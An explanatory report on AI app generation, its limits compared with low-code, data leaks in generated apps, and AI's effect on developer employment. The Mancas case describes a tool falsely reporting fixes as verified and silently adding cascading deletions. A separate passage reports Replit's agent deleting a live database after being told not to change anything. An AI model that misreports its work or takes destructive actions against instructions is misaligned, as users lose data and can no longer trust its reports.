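In AI app generation, a person describes an application in ordinary language and an AI system writes the code to produce a working version. The ambition is at least as old as COBOL, whose designers wanted an English-like language for people who were not professional programmers (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, 2026). Loose, conversational instructions became usable only with large language models, the AI behind chatbots. Lovable, a website that generates apps this way, says its users have created more than 10 million projects. Its competitor Replit reports more than 40 million users, and its chief executive has said that 75% of them never write code.

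Low-code vendors made similar promises, but their products store an app as a visual model. An AI app generator produces ordinary code, which removes some of the limits low-code users ran into.

### Building the laptop app from a description

*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a guide for doctors with little or no programming experience, describes vibe coding as a cycle. The user decides what the tool should do, writes a prompt, tests the result, asks for corrections, saves a version and starts again with the next feature. The guide recommends hosted services such as Lovable and Replit for beginners because they put the chat, code, database and publishing in one place.

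The prompt for the laptop-loan app might be a short paragraph of requirements. Staff can request a laptop for chosen dates. Loans of up to 14 days need no approval, but the borrower's manager must approve longer ones. Anyone with an overdue laptop should get an email at eight every morning, and only the equipment desk should see every loan.

Within minutes a working preview appears beside the chat. The AI system has written the code for the pages, the commands that create the database tables, a login and a timer for the reminder. On a low-code platform, the user would have made each table and chosen each column. Here the AI system made those choices, and others that the prompt did not cover. For example, the user never specified whether a laptop returned in the morning is available again that afternoon, and may not know which rule the AI system wrote into the code.

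The user then tests the app. An eight-day loan goes through and an 18-day loan goes to the manager. A request from the chief executive's account waits indefinitely because she has no manager. The user types, "If the borrower has no manager, send the request to the finance director," and the AI system edits the code. Ong and colleagues advise making one small, specific request at a time, because a broad one may change other parts of the app. If that happens, the user can go back to a saved version.

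One more click publishes the app at a web address. The user has not drawn a diagram or typed a formula, but still had to think of the chief executive. The AI system may have built the app to prevent two people from borrowing laptop 14 at once, since this is a common problem in booking systems, but a user who tests the app alone will not find out whether it did.

### Whether anyone reads the code

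Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for programming with AI in a way that lets people "forget that the code even exists". Some writers now apply it to any programming with AI. Here it has the narrower meaning of accepting AI-generated code without reading it. A developer who uses the same tools but reads and corrects the code is doing AI-assisted programming.

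*AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (Mawson, 2026) cites a survey by the software company JetBrains in which 90% of professional developers used AI coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. An agent is an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as running a program and fixing the errors. The figures measure only use, so they could include developers who no longer read everything the agents write.

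Reading the code matters most for faults that clicking through the app does not reveal, such as a Loans table that everyone has permission to read. A developer who reads the database commands can find this fault in one line. A vibe coder could also ask the AI system to check the permissions, and might well get the right answer, but would have to know to ask.

### Which limits of low-code remain

| | Low-code platform | AI app generation |
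|---|---|---|
| Range of functions | What the vendor provides, plus any code the platform accepts | Nearly anything a developer could write |
| Source code | Often hidden, or useless without the vendor's software | Usually visible, but a vibe coder cannot judge it |
| Repeatability | The same visual model gives the same app | The same description can give a different app each time |
| Testing | The vendor tests the components; the builder tests the rules | The user has to test everything, or trust the AI system's own tests |
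| Hosting | The app usually needs the vendor's runtime | The app can move if the service lets the user export the code and data |
| Scale | Vendor's limits on records and requests, often with a fee per user | Limits of the database and hosting service, and of the code's design |
| Connectors | Ready-made links to popular systems | The AI system can write a link to any system with a documented interface |
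| Permissions | The builder sets them | The AI system usually sets them, and the user may never see them |

AI app generation improves on low-code most in the range of functions it can build. Customisation was the largest topic in the Stack Overflow studies of low-code. Someone who wants the due date to turn red for long loans can now ask an AI tool for this in a sentence. Premise 2 of the obsolescence argument, that the tools remove the coding bottleneck for most business applications, is therefore much more plausible for AI than it was for low-code.

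Access to the source code also reduces vendor lock-in, but does not always end it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues could view the code in all four popular tools they tried (Replit, Cursor, Lovable and Bolt), but whether they could edit it sometimes depended on the subscription. Ong and colleagues list lock-in as a drawback of hosted services because the whole program is hosted on the vendor's platform. If such a service closed, as Honeycode did, a customer with a copy of the code and data could run the app elsewhere, but would probably need a developer, or at least a capable AI agent, to do it.

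Generated apps also handle scale and connections to other systems better, for similar reasons. A generated app can use an ordinary database query to find overdue laptops among 12,000 loans, and the company doesn't need to buy a Power Apps licence for every borrower. But the AI system can also write code that loads every loan into the browser and searches them there, which works well until the table grows. It can write a link to the finance system in minutes, but the link may still record a loan twice if a reply gets lost. An old payroll system without an interface is as hard to connect as before.

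The lack of repeatability is new. Once the AI system has written the code, the app runs like any other program, and the uncertainty returns only when somebody asks for a change. *Vibe Modeling* (Cabot, 2025) contrasts this with low-code, where a conventional code generator follows fixed rules that developers can test once and rely on for every app. With AI-written code, a request to add a projector to the loan app could also alter the approval rule, so the user has to test both.

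### What people without programming experience can build

Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested 100 university students in Zurich on three small web apps, including a meal planner. For each app, a student explored a finished sample, then tried to reproduce it or add a feature by describing it to an AI system. The software hid the code throughout, blurring it while the AI system wrote it. A grader who did not know which student had made which app scored every feature.

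The average score was 0.45 out of 1, and the best student reached 0.83. Students who did well on a computer science test tended to build better apps (a correlation of 0.39), as did good writers (0.29). Computer science scores alone accounted for 15% of the variation in results, writing scores for 8%, and the two together for 21%. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the link with computer science remained, but the link with writing was no longer statistically significant. Students who used chatbots more frequently tended to do somewhat worse.

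The computer science students couldn't have benefited from reading the code, because nobody saw it. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that the students' training may have taught them to divide a problem into parts, or given them the vocabulary to write clearer prompts. This would fit Brooks's view that the hard part of software is deciding exactly what it should do. But the study is correlational, so it can't show that taking a programming course would make someone a better vibe coder.

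The results may also be a poor guide to how an accounts clerk would do. Every student had taken an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming. The tasks were also easier than real work. The sample app showed the students what to build, so they did not have to find out what colleagues wanted, and no task needed a shared database or permissions. But the AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

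A case study from Romania involved something closer to a real business app. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher with no programming background, wanted an app to manage school trips. She wrote most of a long specification in Romanian, drawing on her experience using apps made with Microsoft Access, a database program. Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) reports that Google's tool built the app in about seven minutes, while the computer scientist needed about four hours to build a comparable one in Access.

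Much of the generated app was good. It had nine correctly linked tables, plausible sample data and a polished screen in Romanian. When a user added children to a trip, the app listed only those from the right class. But the pair had asked for an Access app, and the tool made a web app that they could not download. They then spent more than 24 hours testing it and found many faults.

The calendar for choosing a child's date of birth blocked impossible dates, but users could type in any date, including a future one. The app accepted a trip in the year 1. It also let a class book the same trip twice on the same day, which the specification had not ruled out. In one financial query, the column headings were shifted one place to the left.

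A follow-up, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026), describes correcting the app through three rounds of written requests to the tool. The first round listed 27 bugs, ten improvements and 13 general rules, such as sorting every list.

| Problem | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class can book the same trip twice on one day | Solved | Solved | Solved |
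| Headings do not match their columns | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| A user can type an impossible date of birth | Still there | Solved | Solved |
| Users cannot resize columns | Resizing sometimes crashes the app | Works in reports only | Solved |
| The app cannot make a backup that Access can open | New button makes files that Access rejects | Same fault, but another format partly works | Tool removes the faulty button and repairs the other format |

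After the first round, the tool's message described all the requests as "fully implemented, verified and successfully compiled", although several were not. Later messages made similar claims. A user who believed them would have stopped testing too early.

One fault was more serious than anything in the table. In a database script exported from the app, the computer scientist found that the tool had added an automatic deletion rule to every link between tables. Deleting one county would also delete its schools, their classes and their trips, removing data from seven other tables. Nobody had asked for the rule or been told about it. The teacher could have used the app for months before somebody deleted a county and exposed the fault.

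Testing and correction took more than 56 hours, while the tool had worked for just over three. The teacher did about 80% of the testing and correction. The last 20 hours went on retesting the whole app, which turned up no new faults, and she then shared the app with colleagues.

The 56 hours can't fairly be compared directly with the four hours for the Access version, because Mancas and Mancas do not count the time needed to test that version, and they kept asking the generated app for conveniences that Access already has. They conclude that people who are not developers can get a bug-free app from such a tool. Their case supports a weaker claim, because a computer scientist wrote part of the specification, examined the database and designed the testing procedure. The tests they describe cover functions, data and backups, but not whether a stranger could read the children's names and dates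 of birth.

### Apps that strangers could read

Many generated apps store their data in Supabase, a hosted database service. A visitor's browser often contacts the database directly, using a key that every visitor receives. The data is therefore safe only if database rules, called row-level security, specify who may read which rows. Without such a rule on the Loans table, anyone who copies the key can read every loan. Builders of Power Apps portals had made much the same mistake by leaving table permissions off.

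The problem became public in 2025 with an entry in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025). According to the entry, strangers could read or change data in sites generated with Lovable until at least 15 April 2025 because the row-level security was insufficient. Lovable disputes the entry, saying that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting its own app's data. That position is hard to reconcile with selling to people who can't read code, since they may not know that row-level security exists.

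Security firms carried out much larger scans in 2026. UpGuard, which had also investigated the Power Apps portals, ran the largest test of databases. According to Abbi Labs' *security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page advertising a scanning service, UpGuard found about 300,000 websites using Supabase and requested a table called "users" from each. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that UpGuard blamed apps made by AI coding agents. But a website can use Supabase without any AI-written code, so the results are not purely about AI app generation.

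Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, studied only Lovable. It found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase, according to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026). Another firm, RedAccess, searched for anything public made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 or Netlify, as Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports. The firm Claroc looked for apps made with Grok Build, a feature of the Grok chatbot that can publish an app from the chat. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Claroc's results.

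| Scan | Number examined | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher, 2025 (post quoted by Intruder) | 1,645 Lovable apps | 170 had databases that anyone could read | 10% |
| RedAccess, May 2026 (Axios) | 380,000 public items | About 5,000 contained sensitive company data | 1.3% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 (Abbi Labs) | About 300,000 websites using Supabase | 16,326 had readable databases, 9,104 of them with personal data | 5.4% and 3.0% |
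| Crissy Field, November 2026 (KIberblick) | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 24,664 sent records without a login, 7,403 of them with email addresses | 71% and 21% |
| Claroc, November 2026 (Popular AI) | Unknown | 35,578 Grok Build apps opened without a login | Unknown |

The shares differ mainly because the firms counted different things. The 71% is not a rate of leaks, because some apps should send data to visitors who have not logged in, as a shop does with its product list. The 21% is more worrying, though it could include addresses that people meant to publish. The data Crissy Field found included more than 80,000 forum profiles and 200,000 chat messages. Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, reports that about 4,000 apps in the same study leaked data, or 12% of those examined. That would be close to the 2025 rate, but the figure comes from a personal blog and may use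 a stricter definition.

The RedAccess results are also uncertain. According to a WIRED article that Slashdot quotes, anyone could open the 5,000 apps, but only about 2,000 seemed to reveal private data. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* adds that WIRED could not confirm that the data was real. Wix, which owns Base44, said two of the examples appeared to be test sites or to contain AI-generated data. Firms that publish such scans usually sell security services, so they have a reason to emphasise high numbers.

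Many of the apps Claroc counted were harmless, but some exposed clearly sensitive data, including a hospital staff roster and a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care. The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had said that he wrote none of its code. According to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026), a badly configured database at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Strangers could also change the data and impersonate any agent on the site.

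Default settings made some of these mistakes more likely, as they had with Power Apps portals. RedAccess told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and search engines then listed many of them. In *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking*, Fadilpašić (2026) also blames default options for the Grok exposures. On 30 October 2026, Supabase stopped making new tables available through its public interface by default. Existing tables keep their old access, so the owners of older apps still have to check them.

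None of these scans can show whether AI-generated apps leak more often than low-code or hand-written ones. UpGuard's 2021 investigation of Power Apps portals, for example, did not establish what share of all portals were open. Mawson reports that nine in ten of more than 9,000 AI-generated open-source apps had at least one security vulnerability, but that figure does not allow a comparison either. Large programs by human developers often have at least one too, and a vulnerability may be trivial or impossible to exploit.

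### Faults in the tools themselves

Users can do little about some failures. In April 2026 Lovable confirmed a flaw in its service that let any logged-in user open other people's projects, according to SQ Magazine. The service did not check who owned a project before sending it. The person who publicised the flaw said that a free account was enough to read other users' source code, database passwords and chats with the AI system. Most of the affected projects dated from before November 2025. A customer who had written correct row-level security rules could still have had data exposed this way, because someone with the database password may be able to bypass them.

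An AI agent can also damage an app while working on it. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had deleted his app's live database after he had told it not to make changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company announced that it would keep test databases separate from live ones, a precaution professional teams have long taken against human mistakes. People using low-code tools can also delete a table by accident, but a platform that only runs the visual model they built will not delete one on its own.

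### Whether AI makes low-code obsolete

People who can get a working app from a description may see little reason to learn a visual editor. Far more respondents to Flatlogic's 2025 survey had started a web app with an AI generator than with visual tools, which is some evidence for this, but Flatlogic sells such a generator. Cabot accepted in 2025 that vibe coding had become "a solid competitor" for prototypes and personal projects, which he and other advocates had considered natural uses for low-code.

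In a later paper, *Vibe-driven model-based engineering* (2026), Cabot writes that people often announce the death of low-code, and that some major vendors have responded by marketing their products as "agentic platforms". He adds that these products still use visual models and fixed code-generation rules underneath. He does not name the vendors, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is advertising, but some of it is real. By 2025, for example, SAP Build combined low-code with AI assistance.

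Cabot thinks vendors should keep the visual model and let AI help create it. A user would describe the laptop app in a chat, and the AI system would propose tables, screens and an approval diagram instead of code. The user would correct these, and a conventional generator would then produce the program. Cabot calls this "vibe modeling" and prefers it to vibe coding because people who cannot read code can often understand a model, and because the generator turns the same model into the same program every time.

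He is building a version of this for BESSER, the open-source low-code platform he works on. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to operate other software. An agent can use BESSER to create or check a model without knowing how the platform works internally. When the generator cannot produce something, such as an unusual visual style, the agent may write that part as code, working from the model rather than from a loose description.

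The case for a readable model is strongest for permissions. Staff at the equipment desk can question a table entry like "Loans: everyone may read" much more easily than a database command in one of dozens of files. But people can overlook a visual setting too, as they did on the Power Apps portals. They have to look at the right part of the model and understand its consequences, and Cabot acknowledges that users would need at least some modelling skill.

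He goes too far in claiming that code from a reliable generator does not need testing because it will be correct if the model is. The chief executive's missing manager and the double booking of laptop 14 are faults in the model, and a generator would reproduce them. The approach could still save much of the retesting. Mancas and Mancas spent 20 hours checking that corrections to the school-trip app had not broken anything else, and a generator with fixed rules would produce the same code for the unchanged parts of the model. That advantage shrinks as the AI system writes more of the app directly.

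Neither of Cabot's papers includes an experiment, and he has an interest in his field's survival. A fair test would give people without programming experience the same task, have half correct a model and half a running app, and count the faults each group missed. Until someone runs one, his proposal is a plausible design for apps that have to last, while vibe coding is probably good enough for a prototype or a personal tool. Ong and colleagues make a similar distinction based on risk. They think a clinician can be the only tester of a personal tool that uses no patient data, but a tool for a whole department needs a second person to review its logic and a named person to maintain it.

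### Gartner's forecasts for 2028

In its forecasts about AI-generated software, Gartner expects a 2,500% rise in defects by 2028. It also expects organisations to retire 60% of their vibe-coded apps. Low-code vendors such as Appian have a commercial interest in repeating such warnings because they sell the alternative.

A 2,500% rise means 26 times as many defects. If the figure refers to the total, people could reach it by building 26 times as many apps of the same quality. If it refers to defects per app, quality would have to fall dramatically even though AI models are improving quickly. The percentage alone doesn't show which is meant, and checking it would require a starting count of defects, which Gartner's low-code forecasts also tended to lack.

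Apps often go out of use, so the 60% is not necessarily a forecast of failure. More than half of the apps in the largest low-code collection that Rymer and Richardson described were not in active use. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* suggests that hardly anyone downloads many of the new ones. If an app takes seven minutes to generate, a company can reasonably build one for a single event and then delete it. Retiring an app is a bad sign only when people still need it and nobody can repair it.

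## Whether the low-code record predicts the effect of AI on developers

People who doubt that AI will replace developers often argue from precedent. Compilers, fourth-generation languages and low-code platforms each made programming easier. Each time, some people expected programmers to have little left to do, but employers went on to hire more of them. AI also makes programming easier, so people who make this argument expect the number of developers to grow again. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, applies the same argument to all occupations, saying that past technologies eliminated some but created enough new ones for total employment to rise. It also includes the usual reply, that AI is spreading unusually fast, mostly affects cognitive work, and threatens many white-collar occupations at once.

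### Three precedents, or only one

Three cases are not many. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the chance that something will happen again when it has happened in all *n* comparable cases and nothing else is known. The chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 80% for three cases, so even on favourable assumptions there is a one-in-five chance that employment will not grow this time.

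The cases may not be independent either. Computers became cheaper and spread to more organisations throughout the period, which would have raised demand for programmers whatever tools they used. If one long expansion of computing explains all the growth, the cases count as only one trial, and the formula gives 67%.

The earlier tools also resemble each other more than they resemble AI. Each let people give instructions at a higher level, but somebody still had to write every program and work out why it failed. A written prompt might be just one more higher-level language, by Parnas's reasoning, but unlike a compiler or Mendix, an AI agent also runs the program, reads the error messages, changes the code and tries again.

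People who cite programming as their example are choosing an occupation that survived, but computing has eliminated others. Electronic machines replaced the human computers who did calculations by hand, and keypunch operators disappeared along with punched cards. Even for the low-code years, the result depends on the job title. The number of Americans whom employers classed as computer programmers fell by two-thirds while the number of developers doubled, so someone arguing from the programmers' record would predict a decline.

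The failed low-code predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the forecasters expected a shortage of developers, so their errors do not show that experts keep wrongly predicting the end of programming. Some predictions about AI are much more direct. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Amodei sells AI and may be wrong, but Gartner's poor record on citizen developers is no reason to think he is.

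The low-code precedent is more useful for predicting AI's effect on developers if the reasons they kept their jobs under low-code still apply. Whether they do depends on the same five premises, applied to AI agents instead of visual editors.

### The work that low-code left to developers

Low-code platforms made standard screens and approvals quick to build, but companies still needed developers for unusual functions, connections to other systems and much of the maintenance. AI agents now do much of that work. By late 2026 they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic is not a typical employer, because it makes the tool and its staff are unusually good at using it.

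*Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that AI agents were involved in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to existing code) on GitHub in October 2026, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. "Involved" could mean that an agent only reviewed the change, and developers were presumably directing many of the agents. Still, much of this work is maintenance, which low-code did little to automate beyond what the vendor handled.

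An agent could find that the laptop-loan app's overdue list is empty because the filter reads only the first 500 loans, and then rewrite the filter. It could write the link to the finance system and add a unique number to each message so that the finance system does not record a loan twice. If the app's builder has left the company, the agent can read the code and explain it to whoever takes over. The agent may make mistakes in any of these tasks, but citizen developers in 2018 had no comparable help.

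All this makes premise 2, that the tools remove the coding bottleneck, even stronger for AI. Premise 1, that writing code is the main bottleneck, is still doubtful as stated, but it matters less because agents do more than write code. Suppose a team spends 40% of its time writing code and another 40% on testing, debugging and maintenance. A tool that does nine-tenths of the coding removes 36% of the work and makes the team about 1.6 times as fast. If it also does nine-tenths of the testing, debugging and maintenance, it removes 72% of the work and makes the team about 3.6 times as fast.

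Experiments have found smaller gains, but with older tools. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers using GitHub Copilot completed 26% more pull requests. In an early 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI, although they thought it was helping them. METR tried to repeat the experiment, but a growing number of developers were reluctant to work without AI. METR concluded that the tools were probably speeding developers up by late 2025. The agents of late 2026 are much more capable, so none of these results is a good estimate of what developers gain from them.

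### Specification, responsibility and organisational change

AI's effects may plausibly still arrive slowly. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace. They hold this view even though they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

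The laptop app has tasks of both kinds. An agent can run a test to verify that an 18-day loan goes to the borrower's manager, but no test can establish whether 14 days is the right limit, whether the finance director should approve the chief executive's loans, or whether the equipment desk and the finance department mean the same thing by "returned". Somebody has to get the departments to agree. An agent can list the questions, and may well think of some a developer would miss, but it cannot settle a disagreement between two managers.

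Responsibility is another reason to keep people involved. If a generated app publishes staff records, the company will want a named person who approved it and can explain what happened. Before companies can use agents widely, they also have to change their procedures, for example by deciding which systems an agent may enter and who reviews its changes. SIEPR compares this with the adoption of personal computers in the 1980s, which produced little measurable economic return until the late 1990s, after firms had bought new software, retrained staff and reorganised.

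This case is weaker for developers than for most other occupations. Software teams already keep version histories, run automated tests and review each other's changes, which makes it easier to give work to an agent and check the result. SIEPR finds AI adoption concentrated among technology firms and information-intensive industries such as finance, which employ many developers. Organisational delay would also only postpone job losses, and companies do not need a fixed number of people to take responsibility. If one developer can specify and answer for 50 apps with agents' help, a company that used to need ten developers for those apps might keep two or three.

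### Business staff as builders

Forrester, whose analysts named low-code, also considers it a precedent for AI, though mainly for how companies should organise the work. _Velocity IS The ****ing Strategy_ argues that companies need to try hundreds or thousands of uses for AI, most of which may fail, and that the experiments need people who know the business well enough to judge the output. Citizen development therefore "provides both precedent and an obvious strategic framework". In Forrester's 2025 survey, 89% of development executives said that their firm was implementing or planning a citizen developer strategy. That figure overstates actual use because it includes firms that were only planning a strategy, a problem the low-code surveys also had.

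Forrester's examples are more informative than the percentage. A railway mechanic built a mobile app for inspecting railcars that uses AI to check photographs for faults and start repair orders. The railway's data scientists are now extending it to video from the rail yards, so it created work for technical staff. A marketing manager built an app that uses AI to write copy that outside agencies used to supply. If anyone lost work there, it was probably the agencies' copywriters. Neither example is evidence that business staff are replacing developers, but an analyst chose both as successes, and two examples are too few to rule it out.

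Premise 3, that business staff will build the applications themselves, is more plausible for AI than it was for low-code because staff no longer have to learn a visual editor. But, as with low-code, most of the predicted job losses do not depend on this premise, because employers could need fewer professionals if each one directs several agents.

Premise 5 then becomes the crucial one, and the low-code record is a poor guide to whether it holds for AI. More software used to mean more work for people, because someone had to operate even a quick tool for each app. AI agents can do much of that extra work. If a company orders ten times as many apps but each takes a twentieth of the human labour, it needs half as many developers. Nobody knows how long demand for apps could keep growing as fast as the tools improve.

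### Jobs in 2025 and 2026

The main figures on American jobs cover different groups and start at different dates. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts job advertisements. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen count people on the payrolls of firms that use ADP, the country's largest payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2026) updates their 2025 study with data up to June. The unemployment rate for graduates comes from an analysis in the Associated Press article *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026).

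| Group | Figure | Period and baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development postings | Up almost 15% | 24 February 2025 to mid-2026 | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| All job postings | Down 7% | The same | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| Software development postings | Down 27.5% | February 2020 to mid-2026 | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| Employed developers aged 22 to 25 | Down nearly 20% | Late-2022 peak to September 2025 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 |
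| Workers aged 22 to 25 in all AI-exposed occupations | 19% below where they would be if they had kept pace with less-exposed peers | November 2022 to June 2026 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2026 |
| Recent computer science and computer engineering graduates | About 7.1% unemployed | Published September 2026 | Associated Press |

The 15% rise starts from a low point. Developer job postings had more than doubled in the boom of 2022, then fallen to 35% below their February 2020 level by February 2025, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). After the rebound, postings would still have to grow 38% to regain their pre-pandemic level. Indeed Hiring Lab measures the rise from the launch of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It calls the timing a coincidence "that cannot be ignored" but adds that correlation does not imply causation.

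Senior roles made up 71% of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. In a separate analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles made up 69.3% of all software postings in the first quarter of 2026, and entry-level roles only 4.5%. If both analyses define "senior" in the same way, the recovery has been roughly proportional, so the 71% figure doesn't indicate a sharp turn against juniors. In technology jobs, the senior share rose by nine percentage points between 2019 and 2025, mostly at the expense of mid-level roles, while the entry-level share fell by just over one point. Large employers also recruit through universities and internships, so advertisements may understate junior hiring.

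Employers are asking for AI skills. More than 47% of software postings mentioned AI in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Job titles that mention AI accounted for 37% of the growth from May 2025 to May 2026, and many of these jobs were senior.

The payroll data are better evidence about young developers because they count people instead of job advertisements. The 20% fall took almost three years; Tech Times UK dates it "from 2024", which makes it seem much faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in July 2026, shows large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers.

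The 19% figure covers all AI-exposed jobs, meaning those with many tasks that AI could do or speed up. Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same pace as in the other group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Across these occupations, firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. A developer hired at 24 soon ages out of the group, so the group shrinks if nobody replaces her, even when no one loses a job.

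The Associated Press attributes computing graduates' unemployment partly to the huge number of students who chose the field during the boom. Unemployment was also high among recent graduates in general, at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. Many computing graduates still find work, increasingly at smaller businesses outside the technology industry. One student who had sent out hundreds of applications was hired by a civil engineering firm that wanted someone to promote AI to its staff.

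The occupation as a whole shows no sign of collapse. Developers made up a larger share of the United States population in 2025 than in 2021, and their average pay was slightly higher (Lemire, 2026, *The data does not show mass unemployment*). SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and AI

The first part of the downturn came too early for AI to explain much of it. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and higher rates make it more expensive for companies to fund new projects. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and had reason to cut back. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations declining after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT appeared.

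One way to separate these causes is to compare jobs within the same firm in the same month. If high interest rates lead a firm to cut all its hiring, employment falls in both its more and less AI-exposed jobs, so the comparison removes the effect of interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen made this comparison in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) and found that the decline for young workers in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors were at least partly responsible for the earlier falls. They added in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (August 2026) that these within-firm estimates had become more sensitive to the choice of method.

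Their updated study also compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and tests how far other characteristics of the jobs account for the gap in employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25:

| Characteristics taken into account | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
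| All three | 8.0 |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. That doesn't rule out an effect from AI. AI is good at applying the written, standardised knowledge that people learn at university, so adjusting for education may remove some of its effect. But if degree-level jobs were doing badly for another reason, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

Accounting for interest rates hardly changes the result, but this test is weak for software. Its measure of sensitivity to rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make or build things, such as construction. It may miss what happened to start-ups that relied on cheap money to pay developers.

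Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found nearly the same gap when they left out all computer occupations. This is good evidence that the problem extends beyond technology, but it cannot explain why young developers lost ground, because the test excludes them. Developers faced at least one extra pressure in 2022, when a change in American tax law stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

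The size of the gap is also uncertain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Firms in the payroll sample tend to be large, and start-ups may have hired some of the junior workers those firms did not.

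Studies of firms that adopt AI also disagree. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises American research that found junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms compared with others. Researchers in Denmark found a similar pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. The study of GitHub Copilot that used procurement to isolate the tool's effect provides more direct evidence on technical staff. It found less hiring, mainly of juniors.

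Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring probably explain most of the fall in developer vacancies in 2022 and 2023. AI is a plausible cause of part of the weakness in junior hiring since 2024, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of how large that part is for developers.

### Projections to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) still expects computing jobs to grow. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, employment in computer and mathematical occupations rises by 7.3% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5% for all jobs. BLS expects total employment to grow more slowly than in the previous decade, when it rose by 10.9%.

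In its previous round of projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected employment of developers alone to grow 15.8% between 2024 and 2034, adding 267,700 jobs for a total of about 1.96 million (*Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, 2026). BLS expected AI to increase demand for people who build and use computer systems.

These projections themselves depend partly on precedent. BLS says it is generally conservative in adjusting for emerging technologies, doing so, for example, when there is convincing evidence of a long-term structural change. A sudden improvement in AI agents would therefore take time to affect the figures. The bureau's projection for 2020 was too low because demand for developers grew faster than it expected, but a projection that is slow to include new technology could also be too high.

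BLS does expect AI to reduce employment in some other occupations, and projected 5.5% fewer customer service representatives by 2034, a loss of 153,700 jobs. In the payroll data, customer service representatives and developers have followed much the same pattern since 2022, with fewer young workers and more older ones. The bureau's forecast that developer employment will grow depends on its expectation that companies will keep wanting much more software, and that people will still do enough of the work to require more developers.
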